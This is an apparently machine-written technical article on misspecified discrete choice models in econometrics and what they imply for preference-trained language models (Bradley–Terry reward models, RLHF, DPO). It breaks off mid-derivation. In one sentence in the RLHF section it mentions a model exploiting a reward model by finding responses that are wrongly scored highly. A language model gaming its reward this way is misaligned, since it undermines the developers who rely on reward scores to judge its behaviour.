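# Misspecified discrete choice models: what econometrics learned and what carries over to preference-trained language models

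## Random utility models and the ways they can be wrong

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a short list, such as ways to travel, candidates, or brands of car. Economists use such models to infer people's values from their choices. From a record of who took the train and who drove, at what fares and journey times, they estimate how many dollars a traveller would pay to save an hour. Recorded data never predict choices perfectly, so every such model contains a random error, and the analyst has to make assumptions about it. A model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the process that really produced the data. Econometricians have worked since the 1970s on what an analyst can still learn from a misspecified model. Their results are now also useful for large language models, because developers train these on human judgements about which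 of two responses is better, and the usual training method includes the logit, the most common discrete choice model.

Some of the methods came from biology, where Chester Bliss described "the method of probits" in 1934, as the history chapter *Qualitative Variables* recounts. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden recast such models as models of people maximising utility, and he and his colleagues at Berkeley applied this idea to urban travel. Textbook chapters such as *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* still organise the subject around it. Charles Manski asked how much of this approach needed a known error distribution, and in 1975 he proposed the maximum score estimator, which does not need one.

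### From utilities to choice probabilities

Take one person and two options. In the set-up of Greene (2008), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a survey of the field, each option has a utility

U₁ = x₁'β + ε₁ and U₀ = x₀'β + ε₀.

Here x₁ and x₀ list the attributes of the options, such as cost and hours, and β lists the weights that the person puts on them. The errors ε₁ and ε₀ stand for everything that matters to the person and is missing from the data. The person picks option 1 when U₁ is larger. Subtracting one utility from the other gives a single equation,

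y* = x'β + ε, with x = x₁ − x₀ and ε = ε₁ − ε₀,

and the person picks option 1 exactly when y* is positive. This is the random utility model. Nobody observes y*. The analyst sees the attributes and the choice, and has to infer β from those.

The systematic part x'β is the index. If the error is independent of x and its distribution is symmetric around zero, the probability of choosing option 1 is

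P(option 1 | x) = P(ε > −x'β) = F(x'β),

where F, the link, is the distribution function of ε. The logit model uses the logistic function, F(v) = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The probit model uses the normal distribution function, F(v) = Φ(v). Both curves rise in an S from 0 to 1 and pass through one half where the index is zero. They part company in the tails. When the index favours an option by three standard deviations of the error, a probit chooser takes the other option about 1.3 times in a thousand, and a logit chooser about 4.3 times.

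No amount of choice data can identify the level or scale of utility. Choices depend only on the difference between the two utilities, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect. Greene's algebra implies, for example, that a traveller's income cannot help to explain the choice between train and car unless it changes the utility of one more than the other. Scale is not identified because doubling both the coefficients in β and the standard deviation of the error doubles y* without changing its sign, so every person makes the same choice as before. β is therefore identified only up to scale, which means that the data can determine the signs and ratios of the coefficients, but their sizes depend on a convention.

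The convention fixes the standard deviation of the error at 1 for probit and π/√3 (about 1.814) for logit. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) shows that the analyst then estimates β = β°·C/s, where β° is the original coefficient, C is the conventional standard deviation and s is the true one. Noisier choices therefore produce smaller coefficients. If two groups of travellers have identical tastes but one chooses more carelessly, that group will appear to care less about the fare. Even logit and probit coefficients from the same data differ, by a factor of roughly 1.6 according to the lecture notes *Binary Choice Models*, which match the two curves where they are steepest.

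Cramer calls such restrictions "a matter of convenience, not of conviction", and knows of no rational justification for the logistic distribution. The remark covers both the scale and the shape of F. Fixing the scale is harmless because no choice could contradict it, but fixing the shape is a claim about the world that can be false.

### Three assumptions

A more general model lets person i have tastes β_i and an error standard deviation s_i(x) that may depend on the options:

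P(person i picks option 1 | x) = F(x'β_i / s_i(x)).

The ordinary logit is the special case of this model in which F is logistic, s_i(x) is the same for every person and every pair of options, and everyone shares one β.

The assumption about F has the least support. Greene sees little observable evidence for choosing among the candidate distributions, and Horowitz and Savin (2001), in *Binary Response Models*, call it "restrictive and unrealistic" to assume that the analyst knows the functional form.

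The assumption of constant error variance fails whenever some choices are harder than others or some people pay less attention. For example, a commuter who makes the same trip every week knows what each option is like, while a tourist has to guess, so the error variance is larger for the tourist. Econometricians call unequal error variance heteroskedasticity, or scale heterogeneity when the variance differs between people with the same tastes.

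The assumption of common tastes fails when, for example, a consultant would pay more than a student to save an hour and the data do not record which person is which. With more than two options, this also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the logit property that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

An analyst who ignores differences in taste also violates the other two assumptions. If tastes vary around an average β, then x'β_i + ε equals x'β plus a new error, x'(β_i − β) + ε. The variance of that error grows as the options become more different, and its distribution is generally no longer logistic.

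### What maximum likelihood converges to

Analysts usually estimate β by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the coefficients b under which the model gives the observed choices the highest probability. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone facing x picks option 1. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of b approaches

E[ p(x) log F(x'b) + (1 − p(x)) log(1 − F(x'b)) ],

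where the expectation runs over the values of x in the data. If the model is correct, p(x) = F(x'β) and the maximum lies at β. If the model is wrong there is normally still a maximum, and a little algebra shows where. Put p(x) in place of F(x'b) in the expression above, and the result no longer depends on b. Subtract the original expression from it, and maximising the likelihood becomes minimising a distance:

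b* = argmin over b of E[ p(x) log( p(x) / F(x'b) ) + (1 − p(x)) log( (1 − p(x)) / (1 − F(x'b)) ) ].

The quantity in the outer brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The limit b*, called the pseudo-true value, is the coefficient vector, among those the model allows, whose predictions come closest to the truth by this measure. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the argument for any parametric model. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) gives the rigorous conditions and warns that the limit, though well defined, may not equal the parameter the analyst wanted.

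To see how the approximation behaves, suppose there is one attribute with a true coefficient of 1, which takes the values 1 and 3 equally often, and the error follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are far fatter than the logistic's. The true choice probabilities are then 75% and 90%. A logit without a constant converges to b* ≈ 0.80 and predicts 69% and 92%, so it correctly identifies the more likely choice at both points but gets the probabilities wrong. If nine observations in ten instead have the attribute equal to 1, and people choose as before, the pseudo-true value moves to about 1.0 because the fit gives more weight to the observations at 1. The mix of observations therefore changes the value that a misspecified model estimates, whereas in a correct model it affects only the precision of the estimate.

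For logit, the condition that defines b* has a simple form:

E[ (p(x) − σ(x'b*)) x ] = 0.

The model's errors in probability must average to zero when weighted by each attribute. If the model includes a constant, the average predicted probability therefore equals the true share choosing option 1, and Greene notes that the same equality holds exactly in every sample. A misspecified logit with a constant can thus match the overall market share perfectly while being wrong about every kind of traveller, so a good fit to the total is no evidence that the link is correct.

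Misspecification also makes the usual measures of uncertainty unreliable. White showed that the standard hypothesis tests become invalid, and many analysts respond by computing a "sandwich" variance, which estimates the spread of the estimator without assuming that the model is true. Greene doubts that this correction is useful here, because maximum likelihood is not obviously consistent under any of the violations it is meant to handle (wrong distribution, omitted variables, heteroskedasticity, correlation across observations). An accurate standard error around b* is of little use to someone who wants to know β. Greene's objection is about estimating β, though, and analysts often don't need β itself.

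### Four targets

To illustrate models with several options, Greene uses a survey of 210 people travelling between Sydney and Melbourne, who chose among air, train, bus and car. A simpler example, with invented numbers, has only the train and the car. The train costs $60 and takes two hours longer than the drive, which costs $90. If the fitted logit coefficients are −0.05 per dollar and −1 per hour, the index for the train relative to the car is 30 × 0.05 − 2 × 1 = −0.5.

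The least demanding use of this model is to predict which option most people prefer. The index is negative, so more than half of such travellers drive. An error in the coefficients changes this answer only if it changes the sign of the index.

A transport planner is more likely to want a ratio of coefficients. Here the ratio is 1/0.05, so an hour saved is worth $20. If careless choices shrink all the coefficients by the same factor, the ratio stays the same.

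The model predicts that σ(−0.5), or 38%, of these travellers take the train, and that lowering the fare by one dollar would raise that share by about 1.2 percentage points. The second number is the partial effect of the fare, which is the slope of the link times the coefficient. Its average over the whole population is the average partial effect. The predicted share and the partial effect both depend on the size of the index and the shape of F, as well as on the ratios of the coefficients.

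A misspecified model can also lead to a bad decision, even if it has the preferred option and the value of an hour exactly right. Suppose the railway is considering a $10 fare cut. The model predicts that the index will rise to zero and the railway's share to 50%, which would raise revenue per hundred travellers from about $2,265 to $2,500. But if the true link is flatter and the share rises only to 45%, revenue falls slightly, to $2,250. The same model might still be safe for comparing the fare cut with a trip half an hour shorter. Both raise the index by 0.5, so the ratio of the time and fare coefficients is enough to show that they would attract equally many passengers.

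Economists have mostly focused on estimation and left decisions to others. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes econometrics as an inference culture, in which the goal is to recover people's preferences and the best policy is a by-product, and reinforcement learning as a control culture, in which the goal is the policy itself. Training a language model on preferences belongs to the control culture but uses statistical methods from econometrics.

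### The same model inside language-model training

The developer starts from a reference model, a language model already trained to follow instructions, usually by imitating written examples. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who South Africa's president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second, longer answer, so the dataset gains a pair in which that answer is the winner w and the other is the loser l.

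A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to give each response a score r. The link from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(w beats l) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l),

which is the binary logit with the difference in reward as its index. Maximum likelihood then amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the common implementation, which adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into one number. If φ is that state and β is the layer's weights, the score is r = φ'β, and fitting β is a logistic regression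 on the difference between two φ vectors. The railway's model had two attributes, while a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters has 4,096, by Liu and colleagues' count, and nobody chose those for their meaning. In practice developers train the whole network together, so the attributes change along with their weights.

Reward models trained on preferences usually keep all three assumptions of the ordinary logit. The first is that the link function is logistic. The second is that the error has the same variance whether annotators are comparing answers to an easy factual question or two poems, and whether they are careful or tired. The third is that everyone has the same reward function. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model implicitly assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. The logit's normalisations also carry over. Adding a constant to every reward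 for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, and because the logistic error has a fixed spread, the estimated rewards are far apart where annotators agree and close together where they don't.

The next step depends on how the developer uses the rewards. The simplest use is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation of the reward that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged.

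More often the developer retrains the language model to earn high rewards. Pushing for reward alone is dangerous, because the model finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, let π(a) be the probability that the new model produces response a, and π_ref(a) the probability under the reference model. The developer maximises

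E[r(a)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π, and the temperature τ sets the price of departing from the reference. Write Z for the sum of π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) over all responses, and define

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) / Z.

The objective then equals τ log Z − τ·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimal KL-regularised policy. In practice, training only approximates π*, typically with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization.

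Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Solving the formula for π* in terms of the reward gives r(a) = τ log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + τ log Z. The term with Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference r_w − r_l, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

−log σ( τ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − τ log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

This contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so the developer can minimise it directly on the preference pairs. (Machine-learning papers usually write β for the temperature, while econometricians use it for coefficients.) The reward is now implicit, but Liu and colleagues stress that DPO still assumes a single scalar utility and the logit (Bradley–Terry) link. They think an explicit reward model can be better where robustness to misspecification is a main concern, and that DPO is most attractive where the language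 model is flexible enough to represent the preferences.

Under either method the policy depends on the size of the rewards, which in a travel study is mere convention. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving τ. If the reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, and a share p of annotators prefers w to l, then r_w − r_l = log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimal policy satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = (π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

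Suppose the reference model produces w and l equally often and τ = 0.1. The new policy then favours w by about 59,000 to 1 if p = 75%, and by about 4,800 to 1 if p = 70%. In this example, a misspecified link that gets the preference probability wrong by five percentage points changes the policy's odds twelvefold. Best-of-n, given the same two responses, returns w at either value of p.

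## When the assumed error distribution is wrong

Suppose a logit is wrong only in assuming that the error is logistic. Everyone has the same tastes, and the error has the same variance in every choice. The probability of choosing option 1 is G(x'β), where the true link G is an unknown increasing function, but the analyst fits σ(a + x'b) with a constant a. The Cauchy example above had a single attribute, so it had no ratio of coefficients to estimate. With several attributes, the logit sometimes gets every ratio right despite the wrong link, depending mostly on how the attributes are distributed.

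### A condition that saves the ratios

Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found the condition. Group the observations by the value of the true index x'β, and average the attributes within each group. If these averages are linear in the index,

E[x | x'β] = μ + ν·(x'β) for some fixed vectors μ and ν,

then maximum likelihood with the wrong link converges to b* = cβ for some number c. Every coefficient is off by the same factor, so the ratios are right.

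Normally distributed attributes satisfy the condition. For example, if two attributes are independent standard normal variables with weights 1 and 2, then among observations with index v, the first averages v/5 and the second 2v/5, both linear in v. More generally, the condition holds for every β if the attributes have an elliptical distribution, meaning that their contours of equal probability are ellipses. Having it hold for every β is useful because the analyst does not know the true index and cannot group the data by it.

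Ruud's result is not special to likelihoods. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), extended it to any estimator that minimises a convex function of the fitted index, and Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a proof of a few lines. For the logit it runs as follows. Write ℓ(v, y) for the log-likelihood of one choice y when the fitted index is v, which is log σ(v) if the person picks option 1 and log(1 − σ(v)) otherwise. Both curves are concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of ℓ over several values of v is never higher than ℓ at their average. Take any constant a and slopes b, and group the observations by true index and by choice. Replacing x'b with its group average cannot lower the expected log-likelihood:

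E[ℓ(a + x'b, y)] ≤ E[ℓ(a + E[x'b | x'β, y], y)].

The choice depends on the attributes only through the true index. Among people with the same index, those who pick option 1 therefore have the same attributes on average as those who don't, and E[x'b | x'β, y] equals E[x'b | x'β]. Under Ruud's condition this is a linear function of the index, k + c·x'β, so

E[ℓ(a + x'b, y)] ≤ E[ℓ(a + k + c·x'β, y)].

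The right-hand side is the expected log-likelihood of another logit, with constant a + k and slopes cβ. So for any slopes b, some multiple of the true slopes β does at least as well. Because the curves are strictly concave, that multiple does strictly better unless b is already a multiple of β, so the maximum lies at a multiple of β. The multiple must also be positive. A fitted logit's predicted probabilities have the same covariance with the index as the true probabilities, which rise with the index. If the multiple were zero or negative, the predicted probabilities would stay level or fall as the index rose, and the covariances could not match.

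The proof does not depend on the shape of G, which affects only a and c. It does assume that a maximum exists, but there is no maximum if the index predicts every choice perfectly, because the logit coefficients then grow without limit. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, point out that Ruud assumed a maximum exists and that nothing guarantees it. They also study the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of observations with a plane and has no likelihood. They prove that it too recovers the slopes up to scale under the linearity condition, provided the analyst reweights the groups when one is much rarer than the other.

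Li and Duan also showed that, when the attributes are elliptically distributed, the usual tests of scale-free hypotheses become valid once the analyst rescales the test statistic. The hypothesis "an hour is worth $20" is scale-free because it means only that the time coefficient is twenty times the fare coefficient.

### Dummies and skewed attributes

Choice data rarely meet the condition exactly. A dummy, for example, is an attribute that takes only the values 0 and 1, such as whether a train is direct. Its average within any group must lie between 0 and 1, but a sloping straight line eventually leaves that range. If the rest of the index is normal and independent of the dummy, the share of direct trains rises with the index along an S-shaped curve. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so a dummy with a small weight distorts the estimates only a little, though one with a large weight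 can distort them much more.

Skewed attributes, such as fares with a few very expensive tickets, can put a kink in the line relating an attribute's average to the index. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. If the index is x₁ + x₂, each attribute averages half the index, and the condition holds. If the index is x₁ − x₂, then x₁ averages 0.5 when the index is negative and 0.5 plus the index when it is positive, so the condition fails.

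Park and Weisberg simulated both cases by fitting a linear model to data generated by a quadratic one. With weights of 1 and 1, the estimates were about as accurate as with normally distributed attributes. With weights of 1 and −1, the direction of the estimated weights was off by 26 degrees on average, an error large enough to turn two weights of equal size into a ratio of almost three to one. A logit need not do as badly, because the simulated outcome was continuous and fitting a straight line to a quadratic is a cruder error than fitting one S-curve to another. But whether a given set of attributes distorts the estimates can depend on the tastes the analyst is trying to estimate.

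Ruud admitted in the 1983 paper that its assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable", as quoted in Cramer (2005), *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*. Powell, in the handbook chapter *Estimation of Semiparametric Models*, also thinks the condition is unlikely to hold in observational data. Powell finds it more useful in experiments, where the researcher can choose attributes that satisfy it, and adds that the error may be small where the condition holds approximately. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, put a limit on how large the error can be for least squares. Chang and colleagues consider the condition less stringent than it sounds, because an analyst can reweight the observations until the attributes look elliptical. Powell's view seems safer for most choice data, which contain many dummies and small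 counts, because reweighting cannot make a dummy normally distributed.

### Reweighting the observations

As in the Cauchy example, the mix of observations affects what a wrong model estimates. Ruud (1986) also introduced the idea of reweighting the observations, in *Consistent estimation of limited dependent variable models despite misspecification of distribution*, to get a mix under which the model estimates the right ratios.

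Let f(x) be the density of the attributes in the data and φ(x) a density that satisfies the linearity condition, such as a normal one. Each observation gets the weight φ(x)/f(x). If a certain kind of trip is three times as common in the data as it would be under φ, each such trip gets a weight of one third. The weighted averages then converge to what they would be in a sample whose attributes had density φ. Reweighting doesn't change the choice probabilities at each x, so the proof above still applies and the weighted estimates converge to a multiple of β. Powell describes a version that uses weighted least squares on the zeros and ones, without a choice model.

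The method requires the analyst to know f. Newey and Ruud (1994), in *Density Weighted Linear Least Squares*, worked out the sampling distribution of the estimator, and Powell sets out the conditions under which it still works when the analyst estimates f from the data. One condition is that φ must be zero outside a region where f is safely above zero, because otherwise a few observations in sparse regions would receive enormous weights. Estimating a density also becomes much harder as the number of attributes grows, and the method does not work with dummy variables, because they have no density in the required sense.

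Weisberg's *dr.weights* documents a simpler procedure, which is included in the statistical package R. The procedure estimates the mean and covariance of the attributes, draws random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and adds one to the count of the observation closest to each draw. Each observation's weight is its share of the total count. Some observations get a weight of zero, so the analyst loses part of the data in return for attributes whose distribution is closer to elliptical.

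### Coefficients and average effects in simulations

Cramer's 2006 paper, which is mainly about omitted variables, also uses a simulation to test how much a wrong error distribution matters if the analyst does nothing about it. The attributes were two independent normal variables, each with a true coefficient of 1. The errors came from six distributions, which Cramer scaled to the same mean and variance. For each distribution, the table gives the logit estimates of the first coefficient and of the average partial effect, averaged over 100 simulated samples.

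| Error distribution | Shape | Coefficient (true value 1) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | the correct model | 1.005 | 0.128 |
| Normal | thinner tails | 0.956 | 0.126 |
| Two values, equally likely | no tails at all | 0.835 | 0.121 |
| t with 6 degrees of freedom | fatter tails | 1.028 | 0.130 |
| Lognormal | skewed | 1.036 | 0.130 |
| Two values, split 20 to 80 | skewed | 1.005 | 0.129 |

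Only the error with two equally likely values changes the coefficient by more than about 5%. Cramer concludes that logistic regression is "quite robust" to the error distribution, and expects any proper test to detect misspecification this severe even though it hardly affects the substantive results.

The simulation is a weak test of whether the logit recovers coefficient ratios. Its attributes are normal, so Ruud's condition holds and the estimated ratio of the two coefficients had to be correct in large samples. It would have been correct even with skewed attributes, because the two attributes have the same distribution and the same coefficient, so misspecification would distort both estimates equally.

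Normal attributes also explain why the average effects look so good. For a normal vector x with covariance matrix Σ and any reasonably well-behaved function g, Stein's lemma states that

Cov(x, g(x)) = Σ·E[∇g(x)],

where ∇g(x) lists the slopes of g with respect to each attribute. A logit with a constant makes the covariance between each attribute and the predicted probability equal to its covariance with the true probability. By the lemma, the average slopes must then be equal too. With normal attributes, the logit's average partial effects therefore converge to the true ones for any error distribution. Cramer treats the fall to 0.121 as a sign that the average effect is not perfectly protected. But the true effect is also 0.121 with that error, and it is 0.127 with a normal error, against an estimate of 0.126. With dummies or skewed attributes the lemma does not apply, and the simulation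 gives no information about how large the errors would be.

Some evidence from real data suggests that a misspecified model can still manage the less demanding task of picking out the likelier cases. Cramer mentions an earlier study of bank loans in which the data clearly contradicted the logit model, yet the logit classified new loans almost as well as a more suitable model.

Mild errors in the link are hard to detect, so passing a test doesn't show that the link is right. *The Panel Information Matrix Test* (2026) applied its test to a logit fitted to simulated probit data, with up to 1,000 people making up to 50 choices each, and rejected the logit in only about 10% to 16% of samples. This matters little for average effects, which are usually similar under logit and probit. Misfit is also hard to diagnose when some attributes are binary. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026)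 tries to separate misfit that a new link would repair from misfit that requires different attributes, and warns that part of the second kind can then show up as the first. Some errors in the link can't be detected at all from the data used to fit the model, because the fitted coefficients partly absorb them.

### Three options compared in pairs

The Bradley–Terry model often has no measured attributes and gives each option its own score. Its attributes are then in effect dummies, one for each option, so Ruud's condition offers no protection.

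Suppose options A, B and C have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and people compare each pair equally often. Under the true link, the better option wins 60% of the time when the utility gap is 1, 90% when it is 2 and 99% when it is 3. This link is fairly flat near zero and steep between 1 and 2, whereas the logistic curve is steepest at zero. With A's score fixed at 0, a Bradley–Terry model fit to a very large sample scores B at 0.538 and C at 3.145.

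| Comparison | True gap | True probability | Fitted gap | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 1 | 60% | 0.538 | 63% |
| C beats B | 2 | 90% | 2.607 | 93% |
| C beats A | 3 | 99% | 3.145 | 96% |

The fit ranks A, B and C correctly, and its probabilities are all within about three percentage points of the true ones. However, the fit makes C's lead over B 4.85 times B's lead over A, when it is really only twice as large. The ratio is too large because the fit converts probabilities into utilities with the wrong curve. Under the logistic link, B's 60% win rate against A means a gap of 0.41, and C's 90% win rate against B means a gap of 2.20, which is 5.4 times as large. These gaps add up to 2.60, which would give C a 93% chance against A, but the true 99% requires a gap of 4.60. No set of scores can match all three win rates, and the fitted compromise lowers the ratio slightly,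 to 4.85.

A decision that depends on the gaps can therefore be wrong. Suppose a planner can either move three people from A to B or move one person from B to C, and wants the larger total gain in utility. The true gains are 3 and 2, so the first plan is better. But the gains calculated from the fitted scores are 1.6 and 2.6, so the planner picks the second.

The correct order was no accident. Suppose people compare every pair of options n times, and let W_i be the number of comparisons that option i wins. The first-order conditions of the logit make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

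W_i = n·Σ σ(s_i − s_j), summing over all options j other than i,

where s_i is the fitted score. Now let the sum include i itself. This adds n·σ(0) = n/2 to the right-hand side, so

W_i + n/2 = n·Σ σ(s_i − s_j), summing over all options j.

The right-hand side is now the same increasing function of s_i for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. In a balanced design, Bradley–Terry scores therefore rank the options in order of their win counts, whatever process produced the data. In the example, the expected wins per round of three comparisons are 0.41 for A, 0.70 for B and 1.89 for C.

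It remains to show that the better options really do win more often. Let u_i be the true utility of option i, and suppose one increasing link G governs every pair. Suppose also that G is symmetric, meaning that G(−v) = 1 − G(v), so that it makes no difference which option people see first. Then G(0) is one half, and the same step gives

E[W_i] + n/2 = n·Σ G(u_i − u_j), summing over all options j.

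This too is a single increasing function, now of u_i, so ranking options by expected wins gives the same order as ranking them by true utility. With enough comparisons the fitted order is correct, however far G is from logistic. Both steps need the balanced design. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the sums are no longer the same function for every option, and the fitted order can be wrong.

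When the index is a weighted sum of attributes, a model with the wrong link may rank the options incorrectly even if the design is balanced, because the ranking depends on the ratios of the weights. In the earlier railway example, the train saved $30 and took two hours longer, a saving of $15 per extra hour. A model that values an hour at $20 predicts that most travellers drive. If the wrong link has distorted that ratio and the true value is $12, most of them take the train.

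## Estimating without assuming an error distribution

A wrong link can distort the estimated value of an hour, but an analyst does not have to assume one. Suppose that direct trains costing $25 more than the drive attract the same share of travellers as indirect trains costing $10 more, and that the trains are otherwise alike. A direct journey is then worth $15 more than an indirect one, whatever increasing link turns utilities into probabilities. Several estimators apply this reasoning to a whole dataset.

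### The single-index model

They start from the model

P(option 1 | x) = G(x'β), with G unknown.

This is the single-index model. Logit and probit are special cases in which G is assumed known. Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, defines the model more broadly, to include outcomes such as the length of a spell of unemployment. Econometricians call it semiparametric because it combines a finite list of coefficients with a function of unknown shape. A fully nonparametric model would let the choice probability be any smooth function of all the attributes, but Horowitz points out in *Semiparametric Single-Index Models* that the precision of such estimates falls exponentially with the number of attributes. In the single-index model, the unknown function has only one argument, however many attributes there are.

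When G is left unrestricted, the model has no separate constant, because shifting G can offset any constant in the index. The scale is a convention, as in a logit, but here the analyst sets it by fixing one coefficient, usually at 1 or −1. If the fare coefficient is fixed at −1 per dollar, the other coefficients are already in dollars.

At least one attribute with a nonzero coefficient must vary continuously. To see why, suppose trains differ only in whether they are direct and whether they are half price, and that 20% of travellers take a train that is neither, 40% one that is only direct, 60% one that is only half price, and 70% one that is both. If the weight of directness is fixed at 1 and the weight of the discount is β₂, then G(0) = 0.2, G(1) = 0.4, G(β₂) = 0.6 and G(1 + β₂) = 0.7. An increasing G can satisfy all four equations for any β₂ above 1, so travellers value the discount more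 than directness, but the data don't show how much more. Horowitz gives a similar example. A logit would produce a definite ratio of the weights from these data, but only because it assumes a particular curve for G.

The continuous attribute must also vary enough. If fares differ by at most $40 and a direct journey is worth more than that, every direct train has a higher index than every indirect one. A direct train and an indirect train are then never equally popular, so the data give only a lower bound on the value of directness. Ichimura excludes such cases by assumption.

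Finally, the single-index model lets the distribution of the error depend on the attributes only through the index. It allows choices to be noisier when the two options are close in utility, but it can't allow them to be noisier on long journeys than on short ones with the same index, because two travellers with equal indices would then have different choice probabilities. The model therefore drops the logit's assumption about the shape of the error but keeps most of its assumption about the variance.

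### Four ways to fit it

Stephen Cosslett's *Distribution-free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (1983) keeps maximum likelihood and requires only that G never decreases. For any candidate coefficients b, the analyst sorts people by their index x'b and finds the non-decreasing curve that gives their choices the highest likelihood. Wang and Zhou's *Iterative Least Squares Estimator of Binary Choice Models* (1995) sets out the steps. Suppose six people, in order of their index, choose 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the train. The curve cannot pass through all six points without falling, so the algorithm pools the second, third and fourth people and gives each their average, one third. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, and the log-likelihood is −1.91. If other coefficients put the same people in an order where the choices are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, only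 two people need pooling and the log-likelihood rises to −1.39. Cosslett's estimator is the b with the highest log-likelihood.

Ichimura's method uses least squares. With the true coefficients, people with the same index all have the same choice probability, and their choices differ only by chance. With the wrong coefficients, a group with the same fitted index mixes people whose probabilities differ. If half of a group take the train with probability 90% and half with probability 10%, the group's average is 50% and the mean squared error around it is 0.25. Predicting each half separately would reduce the error to 0.09. In general,

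E[(y − E[y | x'b])²] = E[G(1 − G)] + E[Var(G | x'b)],

where y is 1 for people who pick option 1 and 0 for the rest, and G stands for the true probability G(x'β). The first term on the right does not depend on b. The second is zero at the true coefficients and, under the conditions above, positive for any others.

To use this idea the analyst has to estimate E[y | x'b], and Ichimura does so with a kernel regression, which is a weighted average over people with similar indices:

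Ĝᵢ(b) = Σ K((xⱼ'b − xᵢ'b)/h)·yⱼ / Σ K((xⱼ'b − xᵢ'b)/h), summing over all people j other than i.

The kernel K is a bump-shaped function that gives most weight to people whose index is close to person i's, and the bandwidth h determines how close they have to be. Person i is left out so that their own choice isn't used to predict itself. Ichimura's estimator is the b that minimises the sum of (yᵢ − Ĝᵢ(b))².

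Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, put the same kind of estimate into the log-likelihood instead:

Σ τᵢ·[ yᵢ log Ĝᵢ(b) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Ĝᵢ(b)) ].

The factor τᵢ is 1 for most people and 0 for those whose index falls where the data are too sparse to estimate the curve. The computer tries a set of coefficients b, calculates everyone's index, smooths the choices against it to estimate the curve, and evaluates the likelihood. It then repeats these steps with another b, re-estimating the curve each time.

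Aaron Han's *Non-Parametric Analysis of a Generalized Regression Model* (1987) estimates the coefficients b without estimating the curve G. Among all pairs of people in which one chose option 1 and the other did not, the maximum rank correlation estimator is the b that maximizes the number of pairs in which the person who chose it has the higher index x'b. If two people have true probabilities of 70% and 40% of choosing option 1, the chance that only the first chooses it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the chance that only the second does is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The difference, 0.30, equals the difference between their probabilities, so the person with the higher probability is more likely to be the only one who chooses option 1. When G is increasing, that person also has the higher true index, so no other b can give a higher count on average than the true one.

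Han's count jumps as b changes, so the usual proofs, which rely on derivatives, do not apply. But the count compares each person with everyone else, and averaging over so many comparisons smooths out the jumps. Robert Sherman used this in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (1993) to show that the estimator's sampling distribution is approximately normal in large samples and that its error shrinks as fast as a logit's.

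### Why errors in the estimated curve cancel

Klein and Spady's estimator can also converge at the logit's rate, even though it uses a kernel estimate of a curve, which converges more slowly than a logit coefficient. The kernel estimate doesn't slow the estimator's convergence because the curve is re-estimated for every b.

Let g_b(v) = E[y | x'b = v] be the curve that the smoothing approaches for coefficients b. At b = β it equals G. Ichimura derives how the prediction for someone with attributes x changes as b moves away from β:

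∂g_b(x'b)/∂b = G'(x'β)·(x − E[x | x'β]).

Changing b changes everyone's index, and the new curve offsets the average change among people with the same index. What remains of each person's change averages to zero within that group.

In a large sample, the condition for a maximum of the likelihood at β is

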